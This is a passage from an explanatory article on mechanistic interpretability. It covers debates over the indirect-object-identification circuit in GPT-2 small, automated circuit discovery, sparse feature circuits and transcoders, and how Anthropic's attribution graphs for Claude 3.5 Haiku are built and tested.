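| Trained direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

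Redwood had found that the MLP layers contribute little here, and patching the whole of MLP layer 8 agrees. Yet patching a single direction inside it removes nearly half of the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues explain the contradiction with a network of three hidden units that outputs its input x:

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃, with h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the signal, because h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and h₂ could affect the output but never varies. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally transfers part of the difference in h₁ to h₂. This raises h₂ from 0 to 2, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch gives the expected answer through a route that the network never uses. MLP layers have many dimensions that, like h₁, don't affect the output. In GPT-2 small, the matrix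 that produces a layer's output discards at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of its neurons' activity.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied Makelov and colleagues' test to h₃ itself, which both sides accept as the right answer in the toy network. Removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output leaves a patch that produces 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction fails the test too. They also objected to measuring success by the logit difference. In their view, a method whose patch flips 4.2% of answers has found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three such contributions together would change the answer.

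The reply gives reason to doubt the test as a general way to detect false findings, but it does not restore the case for the direction in the MLP layer, because both groups conclude that the layer carries hardly any information about the names' positions.

They also agree about the residual stream, which matters more for the IOI circuit. Makelov and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads write to the trained direction there, and that this direction is close to the one that most affects the name movers' attention (a cosine similarity of 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions). Wu and colleagues independently found that the signal comes mainly from the attention heads of layer 8. Leaving out 8.6 or 8.10, Redwood's two S-inhibition heads in that layer, reduced the effect most, but together they flipped less than 20% of answers, compared with about 48% for the layer's full attention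 output. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in layer 9, where 9.9 mattered most but flipped no answers alone. Redwood identified the most important heads correctly, but its circuit leaves out others that contribute.

### Altered prompts and retrained models

If the model works by finding the name that occurs only once, repeating both names should cause errors. When Redwood inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into the middle of the prompt, the share of prompts on which the model rated "John" more likely than "Mary" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra sentence about John instead left the share at 0.4%, so the increase was not due to the added text alone. The circuit led to a correct prediction, although the researchers admitted that they could have found such prompts without it. The published algorithm has no basis for choosing when both names are repeated, so it doesn't explain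 why the model still favored "Mary" on more than three quarters of the prompts.

Tests on other prompt variants are weaker evidence about Redwood's circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used automatic search to extract a separate circuit from each kind of prompt, keeping 5% of the model's connections. In GPT-2, the circuit from ordinary two-person prompts had a faithfulness score of −0.62 on prompts with three people. But it scored only 0.07 on two-person prompts, and the circuit from three-person prompts scored −0.85 on three-person prompts. Because both circuits did poorly even on the kind of prompt they were extracted from, these results cannot show whether a better circuit would transfer.

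*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the circuit is an accident of one training run. It compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that other researchers had trained from different random starting points. All six were at least 98.9% accurate on IOI. For each model, He, Wu and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads whose activity, copied from another prompt, reliably carried over that prompt's answer. They tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. GPT-2 small needed three heads and each of the other models needed two. At a required success rate of 95%, even the five retrained models differed, with some needing two heads and others three. One model went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training while its accuracy stayed steady.

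These sets are much smaller than the 26-head circuit because they only have to transfer an answer that the rest of the model has computed. The comparison still shows that the exact heads and their number are specific to one model. Other models may share the broader route. In each of six models, *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) locates the information for this task at the second occurrence of the subject's name and at the last token. Removing a few directions at the repeated name lowers GPT-2 small's score to 0.52, where chance is 0.5. This fits Redwood's account, in which the model detects the repetition at the second "John" and then passes the result to the last token.

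### The same heads on another task

In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Redwood again found a small number of heads that directly affect the answer, although not all of them attended to the two names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) studied that model in detail and compared IOI with a second task, in which a prompt lists objects such as an orange textbook, a red puzzle and a purple cup, and the model must name a colour. Both tasks require the model to find the relevant item earlier in the text and copy it. Among the 2% most important heads for each task, 25 of 32 (78%) were the same.

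The heads in an IOI circuit are therefore unlikely to be specialized for indirect objects. Redwood had seen signs of this in GPT-2 small, where the previous token heads behaved the same way on random tokens and most of the name movers also helped to predict repeated random sequences. The IOI circuit is better understood as general machinery for finding and copying, observed on one kind of sentence.

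### What the downloadable weights made possible

Redwood's researchers needed to record and overwrite the activity of every head thousands of times, which they could do with the public weights, without OpenAI's help, training data or checkpoints. Those would have helped them study why backup heads exist, a question they left open. Testing whether dropout causes them would mean training comparable models with and without dropout.

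The weights also let other researchers check the result. Shi and colleagues worked mainly at Columbia University, Wu and colleagues mainly at Stanford, and two of the three people who wrote the paper on faithfulness scores had no institutional affiliation. They all tested the same GPT-2 small that Redwood had used, so their disagreements are about methods and interpretation rather than differences between models. Researchers now also use the circuit to test other theories. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) used the published heads to test a theory of how models compensate for damage, because other researchers had already assigned those heads their roles.

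Because the circuit is well known, it is less useful for testing AI systems that do interpretability research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 described the circuit from memory when asked, including its main classes of heads and several of their labels, though it wrongly credited the discovery to Anthropic. A system that reports finding the circuit may therefore only be recalling it.

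## What else did open weights yield before attribution graphs?

Researchers using open weights found several other circuits and developed most of the method that Anthropic later used to draw attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two notable findings, both in GPT-2 small, were a circuit in which the MLP layers do the main computation and an attention head whose role researchers explained on ordinary text instead of a template. The methods had more influence than these findings. By mid-2024, small teams, mostly at universities or independent, could search for circuits automatically, build them from features and trace them through MLP layers.

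### The greater-than circuit

Redwood's account of the IOI circuit left the MLP layers unexplained. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a task that depends on them. They gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. They chose years that the model reads as two tokens ("17" and "32"), so a single next token completes the date. They measured performance as

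probability difference = total probability of end years after the start year − total probability of all other end years

On 10,000 prompts with the same wording but different nouns and years, the average was 81.7%.

The researchers found the circuit by path patching with altered prompts whose start year ended in "01". Almost every end year is later than 1701, so a component that receives the altered prompt no longer helps rule out 1715. Working back from the output, they identified four MLP layers (8 to 11) and seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9.

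They then multiplied each component's output by the model's final matrix to see which tokens it favours. The heads attend to the start year and favour that year, so they supply the number to compare against. MLP layers 9 and 10 favour later years, and layer 11 favours roughly the first 50 of them. MLP layer 8 affects the output mostly through later layers. Patching its direct route to the output reduced performance by 14%, while patching its indirect routes reduced it by 39%.

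Adding up the contributions of the ten most important neurons in MLP layer 10 gives a rough version of "greater than". No single neuron makes the comparison, because the correct pattern of end years changes with the start year, while each neuron promotes a fixed pattern that its activation only makes stronger or weaker.

The evidence for the circuit as a whole is fairly strong. When everything outside it received the altered prompts, the probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the original. When only the circuit received the altered prompts, the difference fell to −36.6%. The explanation of how the MLP layers represent numbers is weaker. The activity entering these layers arranges the start years in order, but removing the directions that carry this order hardly changed the model's performance.

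The same circuit also recovered 88.9% of performance on prompts about price ranges. On number sequences it recovered only 67.8%, which rose to 90.3% when the researchers added another MLP layer and two heads. The circuit was also active on the prompt "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", with YY standing for two digits, where it led GPT-2 small to wrongly assign higher probability to later years. Hanna and colleagues placed the mechanism somewhere between memorization and general arithmetic, because a stored table of which years follow which could produce the same results.

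### An attention head explained on ordinary text

*Copy Suppression* describes what one attention head, 10.7 in GPT-2 small, does across text like the model's training data, whereas the IOI and greater-than circuits each describe what components do on one kind of sentence. The head is one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit.

Head 10.7 generally keeps the model from repeating words too readily. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In IOI prompts, the repeated word that earlier layers predict is correct, so the head looks harmful.

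The researchers first checked the weights against the whole vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. For 95.7%, a prediction of the token matches the token itself more strongly than any other. These calculations use idealised inputs, so the researchers also tested the head on real text. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most expected next, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own logits. They then calculated

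share explained = 1 − (change in predictions with only copy suppression left) / (change with the head's direct effect removed)

The share was 76.9%. Restricting only where the head attends preserved 95.2% of its effect, while restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained behaviour is in what the head writes.

The account covers only one head out of 144, and it does not predict exactly when or how strongly that head will act. Even so, it covers far more of the model's normal use than a circuit for one sentence template does. The researchers also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so Redwood's guess about dropout can't fully explain how GPT-2 small compensates for missing name movers.

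### Automatic search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, identified three steps that most circuit studies share. Researchers choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decide which parts of the model to treat as units, and then patch repeatedly until only the important connections remain. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step:

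1. Start with all the connections in the model and work backwards from the output.
2. Replace the signal on one connection with the signal from an altered prompt.
3. Measure how much further the predictions move from those of the full model. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, delete the connection permanently.
4. Move to the next connection, and continue until the search reaches the input.

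On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. These covered all five component types in the circuit, and Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68 by hand.

Results on other tasks were less reliable. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference to search for the IOI circuit, ACDC missed the negative heads. These heads lower the right answer's logit, so removing them doesn't hurt the performance that the search is designed to preserve. The results also changed with the threshold, the measure and the choice of altered prompts. Circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard for judging these results, because researchers may have missed connections or included unnecessary ones.

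ACDC must run the model again for every connection it tests. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the effect of every connection at once:

estimated effect = (altered signal − original signal) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the performance measure changes as the signal changes. Standard software calculates it for all connections in one backward pass. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used it in edge attribution patching (EAP), which ranks the connections by estimated effect and keeps the highest-ranked. EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass. On two of three tasks, its circuits matched the hand-found ones better than ACDC's did.

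EAP's estimates can be poor. Syed and colleagues compared them with real patching in a small model and found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation and overstated effects by roughly a factor of two. EAP can still find a good circuit if the important connections rank near the top. Running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining connections worked better than EAP alone.

Later versions try to reduce the error. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, describes how Hanna and others combined EAP with integrated gradients, which use gradients from several points between the original and altered inputs rather than from a single point. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction.

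### Circuits made of features

Faster search made much smaller units practical. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They then used gradient-based estimates to find the features that mattered for a behaviour. The autoencoders did not reproduce 1% to 15% of the variance in the model's activity, so the researchers included the missing part in the circuit as error nodes.

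They tested the method on subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model must prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison favours features somewhat, because an error node can carry much more information than a neuron. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged performance. The circuit that the researchers interpreted in detail had 86 nodes and recovered only 21% of performance.

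Marks and colleagues also used a feature circuit to reduce a classifier's reliance on gender. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The classifier's circuit contained 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Removing those 55 raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%. It also lowered how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. The researchers abandoned the same procedure with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

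MLP layers remained a problem because the link between autoencoder features before and after a layer runs through many neurons and changes with the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced the layer with a transcoder. The connection between two transcoder features has a fixed part, which researchers can calculate from the weights, and a part that depends on the prompt.

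The researchers trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and on Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. To test whether the circuits were informative, they tried to work out what features do without seeing the text that activates them. They traced one feature in GPT-2 small back to signals for a semicolon, a year, a surname and an opening bracket, and guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations. The hidden text that activates the feature included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

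Dunefsky and colleagues also re-examined MLP layer 10 in the greater-than circuit. A few transcoder features recovered most of the performance, while matching that result took many more neurons. The strongest features respond to start years in a certain range and raise the model's scores for the years that follow. But the full transcoder did not match the original layer, and performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature. The work covered a few case studies, and the method did not explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens.

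### What Anthropic inherited and what it added

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's methods paper, describes the core logic of its graph construction as "essentially the same as that of Dunefsky et al.", extended to cross-layer transcoders.

| Part of the method | Earlier work on open models | Anthropic's attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Features | One transcoder per MLP layer | Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later MLP outputs |
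| Connections | Activation of the earlier feature × a fixed weight, with attention patterns taken as given | The same, summed over all the layers a feature writes to |
| Attention heads | Shown as nodes | Included in the connections between features |
| Pruning | Keep the strongest contributors at each step back from one feature | Keep the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output, direct or indirect |
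| Error nodes | Present in sparse feature circuits, absent from transcoder circuits | Present |
| Interface | Web pages for browsing circuits | Interactive tool for tracing paths through a graph |

Cross-layer features were the largest change. With one transcoder per layer, the same concept can appear as a chain of similar features in successive layers. A cross-layer feature can replace that chain. The new pruning method typically removes about 90% of the nodes while losing 20% of the behaviour explained. Error nodes were new to transcoder circuits, but Marks and colleagues had used them elsewhere a year earlier.

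Ideas also moved from Anthropic to outside researchers. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues had already treated attention patterns as fixed. Dunefsky and colleagues say their work on transcoders was inspired by a discussion with Joshua Batson, later corresponding author on *Circuit Tracing*. Developing the basic method therefore did not require Anthropic's private access, although applying it to Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

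### A shared benchmark

Public weights also let researchers compare methods on the same models. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for this purpose. Entrants upload a circuit, or a score for every component, and the organisers test it on examples the entrants have not seen. The main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which is larger than the small open models discussed so far. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and school science questions from the ARC dataset.

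The benchmark scores each method across many circuit sizes. At each size, faithfulness f is 0 if the circuit does no better than a model with every component ablated, and 1 if it matches the full model. One of the two main scores is the average of |1 − f| over all sizes, so lower is better. The table shows this score for some of the methods.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Hard science questions, Llama |
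|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Too slow to run |

EAP with integrated gradients over the model's inputs did best on average. Exact patching did worse on Qwen than the methods that approximate it, possibly because it needs so much compute that the organisers had to use fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

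Outside teams have since improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition where three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. The best method on one measure combined the scores of several existing methods. For IOI in GPT-2 small, its circuits had an average faithfulness of 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact patching. Those circuits favoured the right answer more than twice as strongly as the full model did, so they describe the model poorly even though they do the task well. The benchmark's other score, |1 − f|, where f is faithfulness, penalises this.

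A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a concept the researcher specified in advance, such as the continent a city is on. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions from labelled examples, did best. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the model's activity, which seems to conflict with *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Aaron Mueller helped lead both projects. But the benchmark does not test whether people can understand the features or use them to discover something unexpected, which were the main advantages that Marks and colleagues found. Whether features are better than neurons is still unsettled, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of neurons can be sparse too.

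### Short prompts and weak models

GPT-2 small answered 92% of the benchmark's IOI prompts correctly, but no more than 10% of the prompts for any other task. Researchers cannot find a circuit for an ability the model lacks, so much of the early work concerned names, dates and grammar. The first sparse feature circuits came from Pythia-70M, which is even smaller. Researchers could learn from these models how a network copies a name or compares two years, but not much about how it reasons through several steps.

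The prompts were also short and followed templates, because patching works best when two prompts differ in only one respect. Each project usually explained one behaviour, though Marks and colleagues automatically grouped similar predictions in ordinary text and generated thousands of circuits for them. They had no good way to evaluate the results.

Larger open models removed some of these limits. Llama-3.1-8B answered 93% of the easier science questions correctly, and EAP found connections that accounted for much of its performance. However, a good benchmark score shows only that a circuit contains the right connections, not what each one computes. To explain that with features, researchers first had to train autoencoders or transcoders for the larger model. Marks and colleagues considered this training the main obstacle to scaling up their method.

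## How does an attribution graph work?

An attribution graph shows, for a single prompt, which features inside a model influenced which others and how much each contributed to the next token. To make one, Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLP layers with a substitute built from readable features, calculate how strongly the active features affect one another, and test the result by changing features in the original model. Most of their accuracy figures are for 18L, the research model they developed the method on, rather than for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

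### Training the cross-layer transcoder

The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which has a separate set of features for each MLP layer. A feature reads the residual stream at its own layer:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and the encoder matrix E(ℓ) contains one direction for each feature. Multiplying the two gives each feature an input value. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The result, a(ℓ), contains each feature's activation, and most of its entries are zero.

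The CLT rebuilds the output of an MLP layer from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

The decoder matrix D(k→ℓ) contains a decoder vector for each feature in layer k, which determines what that feature adds to the output of layer ℓ. In a ten-layer model, a feature in layer 3 has eight decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 10.

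Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to reduce the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = sum over layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

sparsity loss = λ × sum over all features of tanh( c × ‖d‖ × a )

The reconstruction loss compares the rebuilt output with y(ℓ), the output of the real MLP layer. In the sparsity loss, a is a feature's activation, ‖d‖ is the combined length of its decoder vectors, and λ and c are numbers that the researchers choose. The tanh function rises steeply near zero and then levels off at one, so the penalty depends more on how many features are active than on how active they are. Without this penalty, the CLT could spread information over thousands of features, too many for anyone to interpret.

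The largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features and was trained on about 3 billion tokens. On average, 88 of its features were active per token. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens, a mix of pretraining and fine-tuning data. On average, 235 of its features were active per token.

Graphs are shorter when features can write to many layers, as they do in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). One test prompt was "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the answer is "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, whose features write to only one layer, the graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph reduced this path to features in layer 1. The average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps long in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph.

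### Fitting the substitute to one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with all its MLP outputs replaced by the CLT's reconstructions. It can run on any text, but an error in one layer changes the next layer's input, so errors build up. The CLT was also trained only on the original model's activations, which differ from the activations its errors produce.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a more exact version, the local replacement model:

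1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns. They also record the numbers by which its normalization steps divide the residual stream to bring it to a standard size.
2. They hold the attention patterns and these divisors fixed at the recorded values.
3. At each layer and token position, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction. These additions are the error nodes.

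The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model, but this is not evidence that the CLT is good. The outputs would match even if the CLT's features did nothing, because the error nodes would supply everything. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match also holds only for the given prompt, because the errors are specific to it.

Once researchers fix attention and normalization, the input to a feature's JumpReLU is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, so they can calculate exactly how much each node contributed.

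### Calculating the connections

A graph has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the likely next tokens. The connection from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation. The virtual weight w(s→t) is the amount by which the target's input rises when the source's activation rises by one. It adds up all the direct routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder direction. Some routes stay in the residual stream at one token position. Others pass through the OV circuits of attention heads, in proportion to the fixed attention patterns. Routes through another feature appear in the graph as separate connections, so they don't count here.

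In an example with invented numbers, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 5 and a virtual weight of 0.3 to a "say Austin" feature, which raises the score of the token "Austin". The "Texas" feature contributes 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 to "say Austin". If the token "capital" contributes 1.0 and nothing else contributes, "say Austin" gets 60% of its input from "Texas" and 40% from "capital".

One backward pass through the model, with the non-linear steps held fixed, gives all the connections into one target. The compute needed to build a graph therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features.

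### A worked example

Anthropic's best-known graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The version below is much smaller, and all its numbers are invented. To compare connections, the researchers divide the absolute value of each weight by the sum of the absolute values of all weights into the same node, so each node's incoming shares add up to 1.

| Receiving node | Where its input comes from |
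|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 0.8 from the token "Dallas", 0.2 from an error node |
| "say Austin" feature | 0.6 from "Texas", 0.4 from the token "capital" |
| Output "Austin" | 0.7 from "say Austin", 0.2 from "Texas", 0.1 from "Dallas" |

To find a node's influence on the output, multiply the shares along each path from the node to the output, then add up the paths. "Texas" has a direct path worth 0.2 and a path through "say Austin" worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so its influence is 0.62. The same method gives the influence of the three sources:

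- "Dallas": 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.62 = 0.596
- "capital": 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28
- error node: 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.124

These add up to 1 because every path begins at a token or an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that begins at tokens and passes only through features, here 0.596 + 0.28 = 0.876. The features leave the remaining 12.4% unexplained.

Real graphs have far too many paths to list. If A is the table of shares for every pair of nodes, the researchers calculate all the path sums at once as

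B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ covers paths of three, and I is the identity matrix. Because the shares come from absolute values, a node that suppresses the output can have as much influence as one that promotes it.

A second measure, the completeness score, measures how much of the input to each important node comes from tokens and features instead of errors, so a partly explained node gets partial credit. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", where the next word is "telephone", the CLT graph and the per-layer graph had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Longer paths probably explain much of the gap in replacement scores. If every node in a chain gets 20% of its input from errors, a chain of two steps keeps 64% of the influence (0.8²), while a chain of four keeps 41% (0.8⁴).

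### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To prune the graph, the researchers rank its nodes by influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of it. They then keep the connections that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of connections by a factor of about 500. They chose both thresholds by hand to make graphs readable. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, keeping 95% of the influence gave a graph with 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, while the default of 80% gave one with 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

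A person then has to work out what each feature means from the texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes and its connections in the graph. Mistakes are easy to make. One feature represented adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, but when the researchers labelled arithmetic features from example texts alone, they thought it represented any sum ending in 5. They could correct this by checking the feature on every two-digit addition, but no such complete check exists for a feature related to, say, harmful requests.

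Several features often play the same role. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", 18L completes the acronym with "DAG", and three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The acronym depends only on the word starting with D, so the researchers group the three features into a supernode. Such groups are needed partly because a CLT splits concepts into very narrow features. When the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", they found no feature that was active on all twelve.

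Grouping features involves judgement. In a graph about Michael Jordan, the researchers included in one group a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Jordan's name, because it contributed to the same step as the others. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *ADAG* (2026) has since automated the grouping and the descriptions in experiments on graphs made of MLP neurons.

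### Testing a graph on the original model

The graph describes the local replacement model, which may work differently from the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) therefore calls a graph a hypothesis until researchers test it by intervention.

For each test, the researchers change a feature's activation, often by reversing its sign, and calculate how this would change the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers. They insert the changed outputs into the original model and let the later layers run. Within the range, they hold the MLP outputs at the inserted values to avoid counting the change twice. They also keep the attention patterns fixed.

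In the acronym example, reversing features had the effects the graph predicted. Reversing the features for a word reduced the activity of the features that promote its first letter. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also reduced the activity of the features that promote "DA".

With attention fixed, the intervention almost always confirms a direct connection, because it sends the same decoder vectors through the same routes that the researchers used to calculate the connection. It is more informative about effects further along. In the Dallas example, reversing "Texas" would almost certainly weaken "say Austin", but it might not make the model less likely to output "Austin".

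The researchers also made choices that made effects more likely to appear. For each group of features, they used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. When reversing a feature did little, they sometimes reversed it more strongly. A feature that promotes A as the second letter had only a minor effect on "DAG" at −1 times its normal activation but a visible one at −5. They suspect they need such large changes because their features capture only part of each mechanism. The experiments therefore give better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size.

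### How closely does the substitute match the model?

Without error nodes, the largest replacement model for 18L predicted the same next token as 18L on 50% of test prompts. The researchers chose prompts that 18L completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy predictions, so the match on ordinary text is probably better. The match is still far too low for the replacement model to stand in for 18L in general, so the graphs depend on the local version.

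The 18L transcoder with 10 million features had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, after adjusting for the size of the MLP outputs. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, even with 30 million features. The graphs of Claude therefore use a less accurate substitute than those of the research model.

To test the influence scores, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the activity of later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence scores was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs of features in the same order. This supports using the graphs to choose which features to study. But the comparison doesn't account for whether one feature promotes or suppresses another, and the nearly guaranteed direct connections probably raise the correlation.

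The results were worse in a broader test, in which the researchers made the same changes to the activity of the local replacement model and of 18L, then followed the effects through later layers. After one layer, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the normalized squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew with every layer, and the size of the effects diverged more than their direction. Larger CLTs matched the size less well than smaller ones. The researchers suspect that the fixed normalization is responsible, because it prevents the local replacement model from rescaling a growing change as the original model can. A connection between features a few layers apart is therefore more reliable than a long chain of connections.

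Shorter paths may also be less accurate. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then strengthen each other over several layers. The CLT graph doesn't contain this mutual strengthening. If 18L works that way, the CLT graph is easier to read but less faithful. Comparing outputs alone won't show which graph is right.

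Researchers disagree about what a good substitute should achieve. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction (matching each MLP output) from replacement (matching the whole model when the substitute runs alone). Despite its name, the replacement score counts as a measure of reconstruction here. The paper argues for judging substitutes by replacement, because a substitute that explains a model should reproduce its behaviour on its own and respond to changes in the same way.

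The replacement score can fall even when predictions match the original model's more closely. In a review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations describe further training for GPT-2 transcoders that rewarded them for matching the whole model's predictions. The gap between the predictions, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

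The replacement score also depends on how many features are active. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four CLT designs, including one that applies a single activity limit across features from all layers. This design had the highest replacement and completeness scores. The JumpReLU design came second on replacement even though its reconstructions were the worst of the four. The paper attributes this ranking to the design's 452 active features per token, which give influence more routes that avoid error nodes. A graph with a higher score may therefore be harder to read.

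### What the graph leaves out

The most serious gap in an attribution graph is that it doesn't show why attention heads attend where they do. The graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it includes the heads' OV circuits, which determine what information they move between tokens, but leaves out their QK circuits, which determine where they attend.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is induction, which Elhage and colleagues had already explained in two-layer models. Haiku's attribution graph shows only direct connections from "Sally" features to the output "Sally", so we can see from it that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" but not how the model found that word among all the others. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this could count as a step backwards from older methods.

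The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that option.

Error nodes can hide a mechanism completely. In one test, a user asked for malware in a sentence with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features for refusal. The CLT's reconstructions were poor, probably because the request was unlike its training text.

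Graphs also show only active features, although inactive ones can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, we need to know why the features for declining were inactive, but a standard graph leaves them out. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin. This method works only when someone already has a suitable comparison in mind.

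An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a record of one run of a program, because it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. They also warn that transcoders can break up geometric structure. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs of addition contain many separate features for particular combinations of digits.

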